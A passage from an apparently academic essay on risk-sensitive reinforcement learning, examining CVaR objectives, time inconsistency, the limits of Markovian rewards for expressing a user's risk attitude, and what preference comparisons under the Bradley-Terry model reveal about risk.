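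Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had already applied the same idea to CVaR in 2011, and Wang and colleagues extend that version to the rest of their family of objectives. The extra number is now what remains of the target. It starts at b and falls with each reward, and on the last step the agent receives u applied to its surplus or shortfall. For any fixed b, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The designer solves it for each b and picks the one for which b plus the expected final reward is highest. In a small test environment where no policy based on the current state alone is optimal, Wang and colleagues' algorithms learned the optimal policy.

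The agent may not be able to observe all of its environment or the cost it has accumulated. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) handles such cases by adding to the state a joint probability distribution over the hidden part of the environment and the accumulated cost.

Even without hidden information, the enlarged state space can be huge. A robot that decides in turn whether to run each of twenty errands, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, can finish with more than a million different totals. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

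### A plan abandoned halfway

Static CVaR has a further difficulty. A small decision problem from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it if we set α to 0.7. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2, the agent receives 10 and has no choice to make. In state 1, it can either take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4.

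Before the run begins, the two possible plans give these lotteries:

| Plan for state 1 | Chance of −50 | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Chance of 100 | CVaR at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0 | none | 50% | 50% | none | 2.86 |
| Gamble | 20% | none | 50% | 30% | −7.14 |

Under the gambling plan, the worst 70 percent of cases are all the losses and all the 10s, which average (0.2 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10) / 0.7 = −7.14. This is less than 0, so the agent plans to take the sure 0.

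Suppose that the run starts in state 1 and the agent evaluates its options again. The worst 70 percent of the gamble's outcomes now include all of the losses and half of the wins, and their average is (0.4 × (−50) + 0.3 × 100) / 0.7 = 14.29. This is better than a sure 0, so the agent drops its plan and gambles, even though it had planned for this state and has learned nothing unexpected. Before the run, the 100s made up the best 30 percent of cases and had no weight. In state 1 the 10s are no longer possible, so half of the 100s fall within the worst 70 percent.

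Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. An agent can avoid it by keeping its original target. The best target before the run is 10. The sure 0 falls short of that target by 10. The gamble falls short by 60 in 40 percent of cases, or 24 on average, so the agent sticks to the sure 0. An agent that recalculated in state 1 would raise its target to 100. The augmented method for CVaR fixes the target at the start, so it produces an agent that carries out its plan.

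Wang and colleagues describe an alternative that is popular in practice. It learns the distribution of future returns and, at every step, picks the action whose distribution has the best risk value. In the example, this procedure gambles in state 1, so its policy has a CVaR of −7.14 when measured from the start. They add that in some environments the procedure never converges to a solution.

With a nested objective, the agent acts as it planned. In state 1 the gamble has a value of 14.29, so the agent plans to gamble there and does so. State 2 has a value of 10. Applying CVaR again to an even chance of 14.29 or 10 gives the plan a value of (0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14.29) / 0.7 = 11.22. But the same plan has a value of −7.14 under static CVaR, and it carries a 20 percent chance of losing 50.

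Nested objectives can also be too cautious. Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or make a delivery that earns 11 unless two fair coins both land tails, in which case it earns nothing. Under static CVaR with α = 0.5, the delivery is worth 5.5, so the agent accepts it. Under nested CVaR, a first tail leaves an even chance of 11 or 0, which is worth 0 because its worst half is 0. The first toss is then also an even chance of 11 or 0, so the delivery is worth 0 and the agent takes the sure 5. If a single draw with the same odds decided the outcome, the nested value would be 5.5.

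The nested value of a policy depends on both the lottery over returns and how the uncertainty resolves during the run. A user whose preferences depend only on the lottery would treat the coins and the single draw alike, so nested CVaR cannot match her preferences in every environment. It might suit a user who cares how a run unfolds, such as an investor who would panic after the first bad month. Zhao and colleagues also note that nested measures are hard to interpret.

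*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. The expected value and, without discounting, the exponential certainty equivalent satisfy this condition, because applying them at every step gives the same value as applying them once. An agent that maximises the expectation of any other utility function U also keeps to its plans if it always applies U to the total return, including what it has already earned. If it applied U only to future rewards, it would treat the person with 1,000 euros as if she had nothing.

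Time inconsistency came up earlier with the Allais choices, where a person makes a plan that she would not carry out. If a user ranks lotteries by CVaR, she would herself want the sure 0 before the run and the gamble once she is in state 1. Asking the agent to share her attitude to risk therefore does not determine what it should do unless someone also specifies which ranking counts, the one she has before the run or the one she has in state 1. Her ranking before the run seems the natural choice if she delegates the whole task and then leaves. If she supervises the task, however, an agent that keeps its old target will act against what she wants at that moment.

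### What dynamic programming solves exactly

Dynamic programming is the standard way to find the best policy when the environment is known. It starts with the last step and works backwards, computing the best value of each state from the best values of the states that can follow it. The method is efficient because the best value of a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which objectives permit this shortcut. They show that such an objective must have two properties:

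- Independence, familiar from the axioms of expected utility theory: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not reverse their order.
- Translation: if one lottery is better than another, it remains at least as good when we add the same sure amount to both.

The best action in one state could depend on what would have happened in another if the objective lacks independence, and on what the agent has already earned if it lacks translation. Marthe and colleagues study tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and consider objectives that change only slightly when the distribution of returns changes slightly. They prove that the only such objectives with both properties are the expected return, the exponential utilities, and any objective that ranks distributions of returns in the same way as one of these.

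Alice's square-root utility has the independence property but not the translation property. CVaR and Bob's squared probability weights both fail independence, though CVaR does have the translation property. In the abandoned plan, for example, the gamble has a higher CVaR than a sure 0 at α = 0.7, but not when each option comes with an even chance of receiving 10 instead.

The easiest risk attitudes to compute with are thus risk neutrality and an aversion that never changes with wealth. An agent with an exponential utility would either gamble in both of Lazzati and Metelli's situations or take the sure 50 in both. The popularity of exponential utility is therefore little evidence of how well it fits the users an agent might serve.

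Discounting narrows the choice further because a single calculation with a fixed parameter no longer works for the exponential utility. Marthe and colleagues mention a method that varies the parameter from step to step, but the agent's best action in a state then depends on how many steps have passed.

Marthe and colleagues show that distributional reinforcement learning, which computes the full distribution of returns in each state, does not enlarge the set of objectives that backward calculation can optimise exactly. It does help to measure the risk of a given policy. If the computer represents each distribution by N points, the error in the estimated CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/N and grows at most with the square of the number of steps. In their test on chains of up to 70 steps, the error grew with the square of the length, which matches the bound.

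Adding the accumulated reward to the state does not contradict their theorem, because it changes the problem that dynamic programming has to solve. The accumulated reward can take many values, so researchers looked for a quantity with a smaller range. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1, and many later papers adopted their method.

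Hau and colleagues proved that this method can miss the best CVaR policy no matter how finely one divides the range of risk levels. In the two-state problem above, with α = 0.5, the best plan is to take the sure 0, which has a CVaR of 0. The method gives a value of 4, which no policy can achieve. CVaR can be understood in terms of an adversary who changes the odds after the agent commits to a policy. The method's error is that it in effect lets the agent choose its action after seeing the adversary's move.

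The same method evaluates a fixed policy correctly. It can also find the best policy for value at risk, the return that the agent falls short of with a probability of at most α. This works because value at risk involves two maximisations, which can be done in either order, whereas CVaR involves a maximisation and a minimisation, whose order can matter. Hau and colleagues confirm that their criticism doesn't apply to methods that track the accumulated reward, but it does apply to published applications, including motion planning for automated vehicles. An agent trained to optimise CVaR with this method may not take the level of risk its designer specified, even if the designer chose the right α.

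### Estimating CVaR from sample runs

In most applications nobody knows the environment's probabilities, and the agent has to learn from trial runs. Policy gradient methods start with an adjustable policy, usually a neural network, and repeatedly change its parameters in the direction that appears to improve the objective. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the standard version for CVaR works:

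1. Perform N runs with the current policy.
2. Sort them by return and find the threshold q below which the worst fraction α lies.
3. Discard all the other runs.
4. Make the actions in the remaining runs less probable, in proportion to how far each return fell below q.

In symbols, the estimated direction of improvement is

(1/(αN)) × Σ (Gᵢ − q) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s),

where the first sum covers the worst runs and the second covers the steps within each of them. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more probable in state s. Since Gᵢ − q is never positive, the update moves the policy away from what it did in the bad runs.

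With α = 0.05, this procedure uses only 20 of every 400 runs for learning. Greenberg and colleagues identify a worse problem, which they call blindness to success. In their maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a limit of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard appears in 20 percent of runs and takes 32 points on average. The short route has the higher average return, but the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

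The standard algorithm failed to learn the long route. At one stage, about 90 percent of its runs reached neither the target nor the guard, and all had the same low return. The worst 5 percent then all lie exactly at the threshold, so Gᵢ − q is zero for each of them and the policy stops changing. The algorithm discards any successful runs. Greenberg and colleagues show that even if only a quarter of the runs share the lowest return, an algorithm with 400 runs per batch has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping this stall within a million updates.

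Their own algorithm begins with α = 1, so that it learns from every run, and gradually lowers α to the desired level. It also samples difficult conditions, such as runs with a guard, more often and corrects for this. In the maze, a driving task and a server allocation task, it achieved a better CVaR and average than the standard CVaR method. In a sample episode of the driving task, the risk-neutral agent had an accident, the standard CVaR agent stayed too far behind the car in front, and the new agent kept a safe distance. In all three tests, the researchers could control how often difficult conditions arose.

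Better sampling may not be enough to measure the risk of very rare disasters. The worst 0.1 percent of a thousand runs is a single run, and the worst possible outcome may not have occurred in any of them. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, therefore estimate the tail from moderately bad runs. They choose a threshold, fit a standard curve from extreme value theory (the generalised Pareto distribution) to the amounts by which costs exceed it, and extend the curve to the extreme cases. Their method did better than simple averaging in simulations and in a financial hedging problem. It assumes that the extreme cases continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones, which is hard to check for events that nobody has observed. An agent's CVaR may therefore be least reliable for users who mainly fear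 rare disasters.

### Choosing an objective for a user

These methods usually take the reward as given. Greenberg and colleagues made the target in their maze worth 16 points, and their algorithm only had to find a good policy for that reward. In preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has to infer the reward from a person's answers or behaviour. If those already reflect the person's caution, applying CVaR to the inferred reward could count that caution twice.

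The methods also address only the uncertainty in returns that comes from chance in the environment and sometimes in the policy. A value of α chosen for that uncertainty does not determine how an agent should handle uncertainty about what a person wants, as the example of Alice's parcels and crate showed.

Someone has to supply the risk level. In Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, α is a setting, like the number of runs per batch. Wang and colleagues write that whether to use static or nested risk is "ultimately the user's choice", but the user here appears to be whoever applies the algorithm, who need not be the person it acts for. Sometimes a regulator decides. Hau and colleagues note that banking regulations have adopted measures such as CVaR, and Davar and colleagues mention that a financial firm's capital requirements depend on its average result in the worst scenarios. Since capital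 is costly, a firm might train an agent to improve its CVaR even if its owners care only about average profit.

Researchers sometimes use a risk-sensitive objective as a training technique for raising an agent's average return, rather than to match any user's attitude to risk. Marthe and colleagues report that, in some settings, agents trained on objectives that overweight some parts of the return distribution have learned faster and achieved a higher average return than agents trained on the average directly. They suggest that the changed objective alters how the agent explores.

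Wang and colleagues measure an algorithm's regret by how far its policies fall short of the best possible value of the chosen objective, whereas risk alignment measures regret by the user's own certainty equivalents. Suppose an agent maximises CVaR with α = 0.5 and has to choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 16 or 4. The worst half of the gamble is worth 4, so the agent takes the 5 and has no regret by its own objective. But Alice values the gamble at 9 and Bob values it at 7, so the agent's regret is 4 for Alice and 2 for Bob. An agent that maximised the average return would have gambled, as both of these cautious users would prefer, so making an agent risk-averse can move its choices further from what a risk-averse user wants.

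An objective other than average reward does not necessarily fit how people choose. Wang and colleagues motivate their work partly by the Allais choices, which an agent that maximises average reward cannot reproduce. As we saw earlier, CVaR of the money cannot reproduce them either, and neither can the exponential objective, because it is a form of expected utility.

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning offers objectives and ways to optimise them. Risk alignment requires choosing one that ranks the lotteries an agent will face as its user would. For Alice, that objective is the expected square root of the return, with her accumulated earnings included in the state. For Bob, it is an average that gives more weight to worse returns, one of the static objectives that Zhao and colleagues study. A risk-neutral user needs only the standard expected return. Choosing an objective requires evidence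 about the user's attitude to risk, which none of the algorithms described here collects.

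## Whether maximising the expected learned reward is already enough

An agent that learns its reward from a user may not need a special objective to take risks as she would. The learned reward doesn't have to measure money or parcels. If Alice's answers lead the agent to score each outcome by how good it is for her, the scores already reflect her caution, and an agent that maximises their average will act on it. The argument runs as follows:

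1. The user's ranking of lotteries over trajectories satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the expectation of some utility function u represents it.
2. The learned reward gives every trajectory a return equal to u, up to scale and offset.
3. The agent maximises its expected return, so it is risk-aligned.

The reasoning is valid because the scale and offset of u don't affect which of two lotteries has the higher expectation, so the agent ranks lotteries as the user does. In the running example, if the reward is the square root of the amount, an ordinary agent takes the sure 5 over the even chance of 11 or 0, as Alice wants.

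If the reward is right, a risk-sensitive objective can do harm. Suppose Alice's agent chooses between a sure 8 and an even chance of 16 or 4, and her reward is the square root of the amount. The gamble's expected reward is 3 and the sure 8 gives 2.83, so an agent that maximises expected reward correctly gambles. An agent that maximised conditional value at risk with α = 0.5 would score the gamble at 2 and take the 8, because it would add risk aversion to a reward that already reflects Alice's.

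Training only approximately maximises expected return, but every objective has this problem. The argument therefore depends on whether users rank lotteries by expected utility and whether a reward can express that utility.

### Rankings that no reward can represent

People who make the Allais choices violate the independence axiom, and so does Bob, who squares the probability of a gain. If Bob cares only about the amount he ends up with, no reward can make an ordinary agent always choose as he would. To match his choices between a sure amount and a chance of a single prize, the reward must be the square root of the amount, up to scale and offset, as it is for Alice. But with that reward, the agent prefers an even chance of 16 or 4 to a sure 8, as Alice does, while Bob prefers the sure 8.

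A user who sets a hard limit violates independence too. Suppose she wants the highest average return with at most a 10 percent chance of ending with nothing. She prefers a sure 5 to the gamble because the gamble breaks her limit. Now suppose that whichever option she chooses applies only 20 percent of the time, and she gets 5 otherwise. The gamble then leaves her with nothing in 10 percent of cases and averages 5.1, so she prefers it. Michael Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, along with a case in which a constraint violates continuity.

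Other users may not have a complete ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals whose parts are comparable and share a common measure. A reward therefore can't encode the goals of a user who can't rank justice against mercy, or who wouldn't risk a death for any number of parcels.

Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a person's goals from how she pursues them. Their theorems assume only that she can express her goals rationally. This answer works for someone like Savage, who decided on reflection that his Allais choices were a mistake, but not for Bob if his attitude to risk is rational, as Buchak holds. An agent that maximised expected utility on his behalf would then be correcting his preferences instead of acting on them. Designers can use an objective that does not require the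 independence axiom. For instance, *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) defines the value of a decision process under cumulative prospect theory alongside its expected utility.

A utility function over trajectories also leaves out what could have happened but did not. The client whose adviser secretly gambled with her savings may object even though the bet made money. If she values safety for its own sake, she would judge the same events differently had they involved no danger. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) raises this difficulty for preference-based learning, because when actions risked a bad result that did not occur, it is unclear whether to judge the actions or the actual result.

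Skalse and Abate call tasks that depend on what is possible "modal". Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. They prove that for any single environment, some ordinary reward expresses a given modal task. But no single reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the task depends on possibilities only trivially.

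### Why a second reward cannot add caution

Alice maximises expected utility, so the first step of the argument holds for her. But her utility is the square root of her total return, and a standard reward adds to the return one step at a time. Let R₁ be a Markovian reward that measures what she earns, and G₁ its return. The argument requires a second Markovian reward R₂ whose return G₂ equals √G₁ on every trajectory.

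Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists. Their Theorem 2 concerns any two Markovian rewards with the same discount factor γ of at least 0.5. Suppose that for all infinite trajectories τ and τ′,

G₁(τ) ≤ G₁(τ′) exactly when G₂(τ) ≤ G₂(τ′).

Then there are numbers a and b, with b positive, such that G₁ = bG₂ + a on every trajectory. Taking square roots preserves the order of returns, so a return equal to √G₁ would satisfy the theorem's condition. But √G₁ is not an affine function of G₁, so no Markovian reward can produce it.

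For example, let γ = 0.5, and suppose each step has a reward of 0, 5 or 11. The discounted weights of all the steps in a trajectory add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so repeating the step with reward 5 forever gives a return of 10. A trajectory made up only of steps with rewards 0 and 11 can also have a return of 10. The steps with reward 11 need a total weight of 10/11, which is possible because any number between 0 and 2 is a sum of some of the terms 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

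A second reward that orders trajectories the same way must also give these two trajectories equal returns. Suppose it assigns 0 to the worst kind of step, c to the best and m to the one in between. Then 2m = (10/11)c, so m is 5/11 of c, as before. Alice's utility would require a proportion of √5/√11, or about 0.67, instead of 0.45. The order of the sure trajectories already fixes m relative to c, so m cannot be adjusted to match the curvature of her utility. Skalse and Abate's proof applies this reasoning to every pair of steps. The proof requires γ to be at least 0.5 so that some sequence of two kinds of step can divide the total weight between them in any proportion.

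They leave open whether the theorem requires this condition, but the theorem does fail for some small discount factors. Suppose γ = 0.1 and one reward makes each step worth 0, 5 or 11. The first step at which two trajectories differ then always determines which return is higher, because later steps are discounted too heavily to reverse the difference. The same is true of a second reward that replaces these values with 0, √5 and √11. The two rewards therefore order all trajectories alike, although neither return is a straight-line function of the other. This exception matters little in practice because designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

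Skalse and Abate derive corollaries for the standard risk-averse utility functions. Provided that R₁ distinguishes between some trajectories, no Markovian reward has a return equal to any of these:

| Utility | Return that a second reward would need | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −exp(αG₁) | α is not 0 |
| Isoelastic | G₁ to the power 1 − α, or ln G₁ | α is positive and not 1 for the power |
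| Quadratic | G₁ − αG₁² | α is positive and G₁ never exceeds 1/(2α) |

Alice's utility is the isoelastic case with α = 0.5. A negative α in the exponential case gives the risk-averse utility discussed earlier.

The paper's intuition is that the average of a Markovian return can always be maximised by a policy that depends only on the current state, whereas Alice's choice between the sure 5 and the gamble depends on what she already has. If the state does not record her earnings, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can favour the right choice in every case.

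A designer can still make an agent more cautious through its reward, but only by changing how it ranks some sure trajectories. For example, the agent that takes the square root of each step's reward declines the gamble for Alice but, as we saw earlier, makes mistakes about the task.

The theorem also implies that once a reward learner knows how a user orders all sure trajectories, assuming a Markovian reward fixes how it will treat risk for her, whatever her actual attitude to risk. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove that comparisons between partial trajectories can determine a person's ranking of lotteries over infinite ones. One of their two axioms is that a reward on states and actions expresses that ranking. They adopt this axiom without deriving it from more basic ones, to concentrate on what else alignment requires, so their proof does not show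 that the assumption holds for a user like Alice.

### What a summed reward assumes

Several theorists have asked which preferences a reward can express in general. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) begins with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over trajectories. These axioms give each trajectory a utility but do not relate the utilities of different trajectories to one another.

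They then add an axiom called memorylessness: what happened before the agent reached a state must not affect how the user compares what may follow. Under this axiom, the utility of a step followed by a trajectory τ takes the form

u(step, then τ) = r + m × u(τ).

Each step has a reward r and a positive multiplier m, which scales the value of everything that comes later. The standard sum of rewards, where m is always 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity.

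An axiom that Bowling and colleagues propose helps to explain what additivity demands. In its undiscounted form, it concerns an even chance of two histories, h₁ and h₂, and an extra step t that we add to the beginning of one of them. The user must not care which history receives it:

½(t, then h₁) + ½h₂ is exactly as good as ½(t, then h₂) + ½h₁.

Bowling and colleagues interpret this axiom as indifference about which history is delayed. For a user who cares only about her total earnings, however, it amounts to risk neutrality in that total. Suppose h₁ earns 11, h₂ earns nothing, and the extra step earns 11. If the two histories are equally likely, adding the step to h₁ gives an even chance of 22 or 0, while adding it to h₂ gives a sure 11. The axiom requires the user to find these equally good, but Alice values the first at only 5.5.

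A user with an exponential utility is in between. Without discounting, her past earnings don't affect her choices, so she satisfies memorylessness, but she is not risk-neutral. Her utility for a total of G can be written as 1 − exp(−aG), and it has the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe if a step that earns x has

r = 1 − exp(−ax) and m = exp(−ax).

With a = 0.1, earning 11 gives a reward of about 0.67 and reduces the value of all later rewards to a third. A sure 5 is worth 0.39 and the gamble 0.33, so she takes the 5. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) uses the same property of exponential utility to turn risk-averse optimisation of a sum into optimisation of a product.

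This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's corollary about exponential utility, which assumes the same discount factor at every step. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, between 0 and 1. Their version therefore covers the exponential user as long as no step loses money, because exp(−ax) is then at most 1. Ordinary rewards are enough for her only if we count a discount that varies with her earnings as ordinary. Even that is not enough for Alice, because her preference between 5 and the gamble changes with her past earnings, which violates memorylessness.

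Pitis derives a similar formula from seven axioms and allows the multiplier to exceed 1. In his main example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, rewards that give the best plan its true utility assign values of −30 and −20 to two other plans whose true utilities are 100 and 0, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that this reversal happens for every fixed discount factor below 1.

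He also proves that any preferences satisfying his axioms share an optimal policy with some decision process that has a fixed discount factor. If we ask only for choice alignment in one environment, a suitable reward exists for any policy that takes one definite action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that we can assign +1 to that action and −1 to all others. This works even for Bob in the running example, where we reward the safe action.

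But we can only choose this reward if we already know what Bob wants the agent to do. If the prize in the gamble rises from 11 to 110, Bob values the gamble at 27.5, but the agent still takes the 5. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Ranking alignment is therefore the more useful test. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn practitioners of inverse reinforcement learning that a reward may not adequately capture an agent's preferences unless those preferences satisfy additivity as well as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

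### Rewards that record the past

Skalse and Abate prove their theorem over every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the environment. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, in which the agent can reach each state by only one route and receives no reward after the end of a branch. In these environments, a second reward can make the return any function of the first return, because the state determines how much reward the agent has already received.

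Suppose chance gives Alice's agent either 0 or 20, and it then chooses between the sure 5 and the gamble. If these two situations are different states, we can set the reward for the final step to the increase in her utility. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows:

| Already earned | Reward for the sure 5 | Average reward for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½√11 = 1.66 |
| 20 | √25 − √20 = 0.528 | ½(√31 − √20) = 0.548 |

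The agent takes the 5 in the first state and gambles in the second, as Alice would. But this reward would not match her preferences in other environments. If the first payment fell from 20 to 5, she would want the sure 5, but an agent maximising the old reward would still gamble. And if two routes with different earnings led to the same state, a reward that depends only on the state and action could not be right for both. Skalse and Abate also object that constructing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

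The rewards in the table are an instance of a general formula. Bowling and colleagues show that, if a reward may depend on the whole history h, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms alone are enough. The reward for the next step t can simply be the change in utility,

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h).

When we add up these changes, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the complete trajectory. However, an agent may need a perfect memory of the past to compute such a reward. For Alice, it is enough to add the accumulated reward to the state, as Bäuerle and Rieder do. The agent can keep this running total in any environment, so the reward remains correct when the odds or the routes change.

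With that addition, ordinary reward maximisation is enough for Alice, but it is less of an alternative to risk-sensitive reinforcement learning than it first seemed. Maximising an ordinary expected return, with the running total in the agent's state and U built into its reward, is the same as maximising E[U(G)], and a designer still has to find out what U is.

Even if an agent tracks its running total of rewards, maximising expected reward cannot replace every objective. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents that keep a record of past rewards. It proves that a suitable reward can replace an objective defined on the distribution of returns only if the objective meets two conditions. The objective must be an expected utility, and it must be indifferent to the discount factor, meaning that shrinking all returns by that factor doesn't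 change their ranking. Bob's squared weights and conditional value at risk fail the first condition. An exponential utility fails the second when there is discounting.

The result qualifies a suggestion by Bowling and colleagues. In their example, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It maximises the mean return minus a penalty on variance. If the odds are even and the penalty is 3 times the variance, always choosing 1 yields a return of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always yields a return of 1, for a score of 1. The best policy therefore depends on the first reward, so Bowling and colleagues propose adding that reward to the state.

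This makes it possible to reward the right actions in the example. But the objective also violates independence, because it ranks a sure 2 above a sure 1, yet ranks an even chance of 2 or 1 below a sure 1. No reward can reproduce that ranking of lotteries, however much of the past the state records. Here the objective seems to be at fault, since few users would turn down a chance of getting more without risking getting less.

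Even when a suitable reward exists, as it does for Alice, an agent may not learn it. Christiano and colleagues' method predicts a reward for each step of a clip and adds these up. Skalse and Abate observe that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markovian reward in this way, so the algorithms assume that the user has none of the attitudes the theorem excludes. A network that scores whole trajectories, or receives the running total as an input, would avoid this limitation, but the user's answers would still have to contain enough information to determine u.

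### One score for a whole response

A language model trained by RLHF typically receives one score for each finished response. The training objective then does not add up rewards within the response, so Skalse and Abate's theorem does not limit the score. The same is true if we treat each word as a step. The state is then the prompt and the text so far, and only one sequence of words leads to it, so the process has the tree shape of their exception. Their objection that the fix does not transfer is weaker here, because the state contains the whole text wherever developers use the model.

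However, the score applies to the text, not to what happens to the user afterwards. Suppose Bob asks a model whether to accept the gamble or take the sure 5. Each piece of advice leads to a lottery, and the score has to reflect the value of that whole lottery. A rater who knows Bob can give 2.75 to advice to gamble and 5 to advice to take the 5, which is how he values them. These scores can serve Bob even though he violates independence, because the rater has already combined the outcomes as he would.

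The score then depends on the odds the rater had in mind. If the chance of winning 11 rises to 90 percent, Bob values the gamble at 8.91 and would want the opposite advice. The model can account for this only if the prompt includes the odds or the model can estimate them, and if the learned scores respond to them correctly.

A developer could instead score the actual result. Training would then average over good and bad outcomes. This suits Alice if the score is the square root of what she receives, but it doesn't suit Bob.

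Scoring each task separately also causes problems when a user's results add up. If Alice delegates a hundred independent choices like the one in the running example, a model scored by the square root of each result takes the safe 5 every time and leaves her with 500. Gambling every time would be worth about 549 to her, because the good and bad results largely even out. To serve her well, the model's score would have to depend on her total across all hundred tasks.

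## What comparisons between trajectories reveal about risk

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns about its user only from her comparisons of trajectories. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz identify two obstacles to training a risk-aligned agent this way. The comparisons may contain no information about risk, and the learning algorithm does not model risk, so it could not use such information. The safe and risky policies demonstrate the first problem.

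### Comparing outcomes gives only an order

If Alice, Bob and a risk-neutral user compare clips of completed runs that returned 0, 5 and 11, they will all prefer 11 to 5 and 5 to 0, because they all want higher returns. They disagree only about whether to take an even chance of 11 or 0 over a sure 5, but each clip of the risky policy shows only a win or a loss. If users make no mistakes, the agent cannot learn from any number of these comparisons whether to take the sure 5.

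Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, under the usual assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. In their example, a safe action yields 0, while a risky action yields either a prize or −10, with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected reward should take the risk if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases the user ranks the prize above 0 and 0 above −10, so both reward functions fit her answers perfectly, yet they lead to opposite actions.

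*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as sufficient for a given purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also produce the same result, such as the same optimal policy. By this test, error-free comparisons of complete runs are sufficient in a deterministic environment, where the agent only needs to know which run is best, but not when the agent has to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble.

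### How the Bradley-Terry model turns inconsistency into a risk attitude

People do make mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry model uses them to decide how far apart the scores should be. If a user prefers A to B in a proportion p of her answers, the fitted difference between their scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A proportion of 73 percent gives a difference of about 1, and 88 percent gives about 2. The table applies this to two users who rank the outcomes identically but choose inconsistently on different comparisons.

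| | Prefers 11 to 5 | Prefers 5 to 0 | Scores of 0, 5 and 11 | Average score of the gamble | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 73% | 88% | 0, 2, 3 | 1.5 | Safe 5 |
| Second user | 88% | 73% | 0, 1, 3 | 1.5 | Gamble |

Neither user has expressed a view about the gamble. The agent chooses the safe option for the first user only because she is more consistent when comparing 5 with 0 than when comparing 11 with 5.

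At other odds, the agent gambles whenever the chance of 11 exceeds the ratio of 5's score to 11's score. This threshold is two thirds for the first user and one third for the second. Alice's threshold is √5/√11, or about 67 percent, so the first agent would happen to suit her very well. But it would make the same choices for a risk-neutral user who gave the same answers.

The threshold depends on how a user's mistakes divide between the two comparisons, not on the overall amount of noise. If the first user became more careful and both differences doubled, the scores would be 0, 4 and 6, and the threshold would still be two thirds. But a few mistakes in one comparison can change the agent's choice. If a careful user prefers 5 to 0 in 999 of 1,000 answers and 11 to 5 in 990, the fitted differences are about 6.9 and 4.6, and the agent chooses the safe option. If she had made the nine additional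 mistakes when comparing 5 with 0 instead, the agent would gamble.

If a user never makes a mistake when comparing trajectories, the fit keeps improving as the differences between scores grow, so no finite scores are best. The spacing between scores, and therefore the agent's attitude towards risk, then depends on details of the training procedure, such as when it stops.

How much risk the agent takes for a user also depends on how often we assume people press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10 percent of answers are random. Under the same assumption, the first user's fitted differences become about 1.13 and 2.47, and the threshold rises slightly, from 67 to 69 percent.

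Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair of responses, rather than repeated answers from one user. A neural network can still fit a spacing between responses by pooling similar pairs, but the answers often come from different people. Some of the inconsistency in the pooled answers is then disagreement between raters, which is even less related to any one user's attitude towards risk than that user's own inconsistency.

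### Whether consistency measures importance

One could defend the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that people hesitate more between options of nearly equal value, so their consistency would be evidence of how much better one option is. This works if the noise has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues note that, given enough data, the relative sizes of rewards can be inferred from such noise, but that this depends heavily on its exact structure. Researchers usually introduce this noise to represent human error, and Knox and colleagues call it "an undesirable crutch" for an algorithm to rely on noise this specific.

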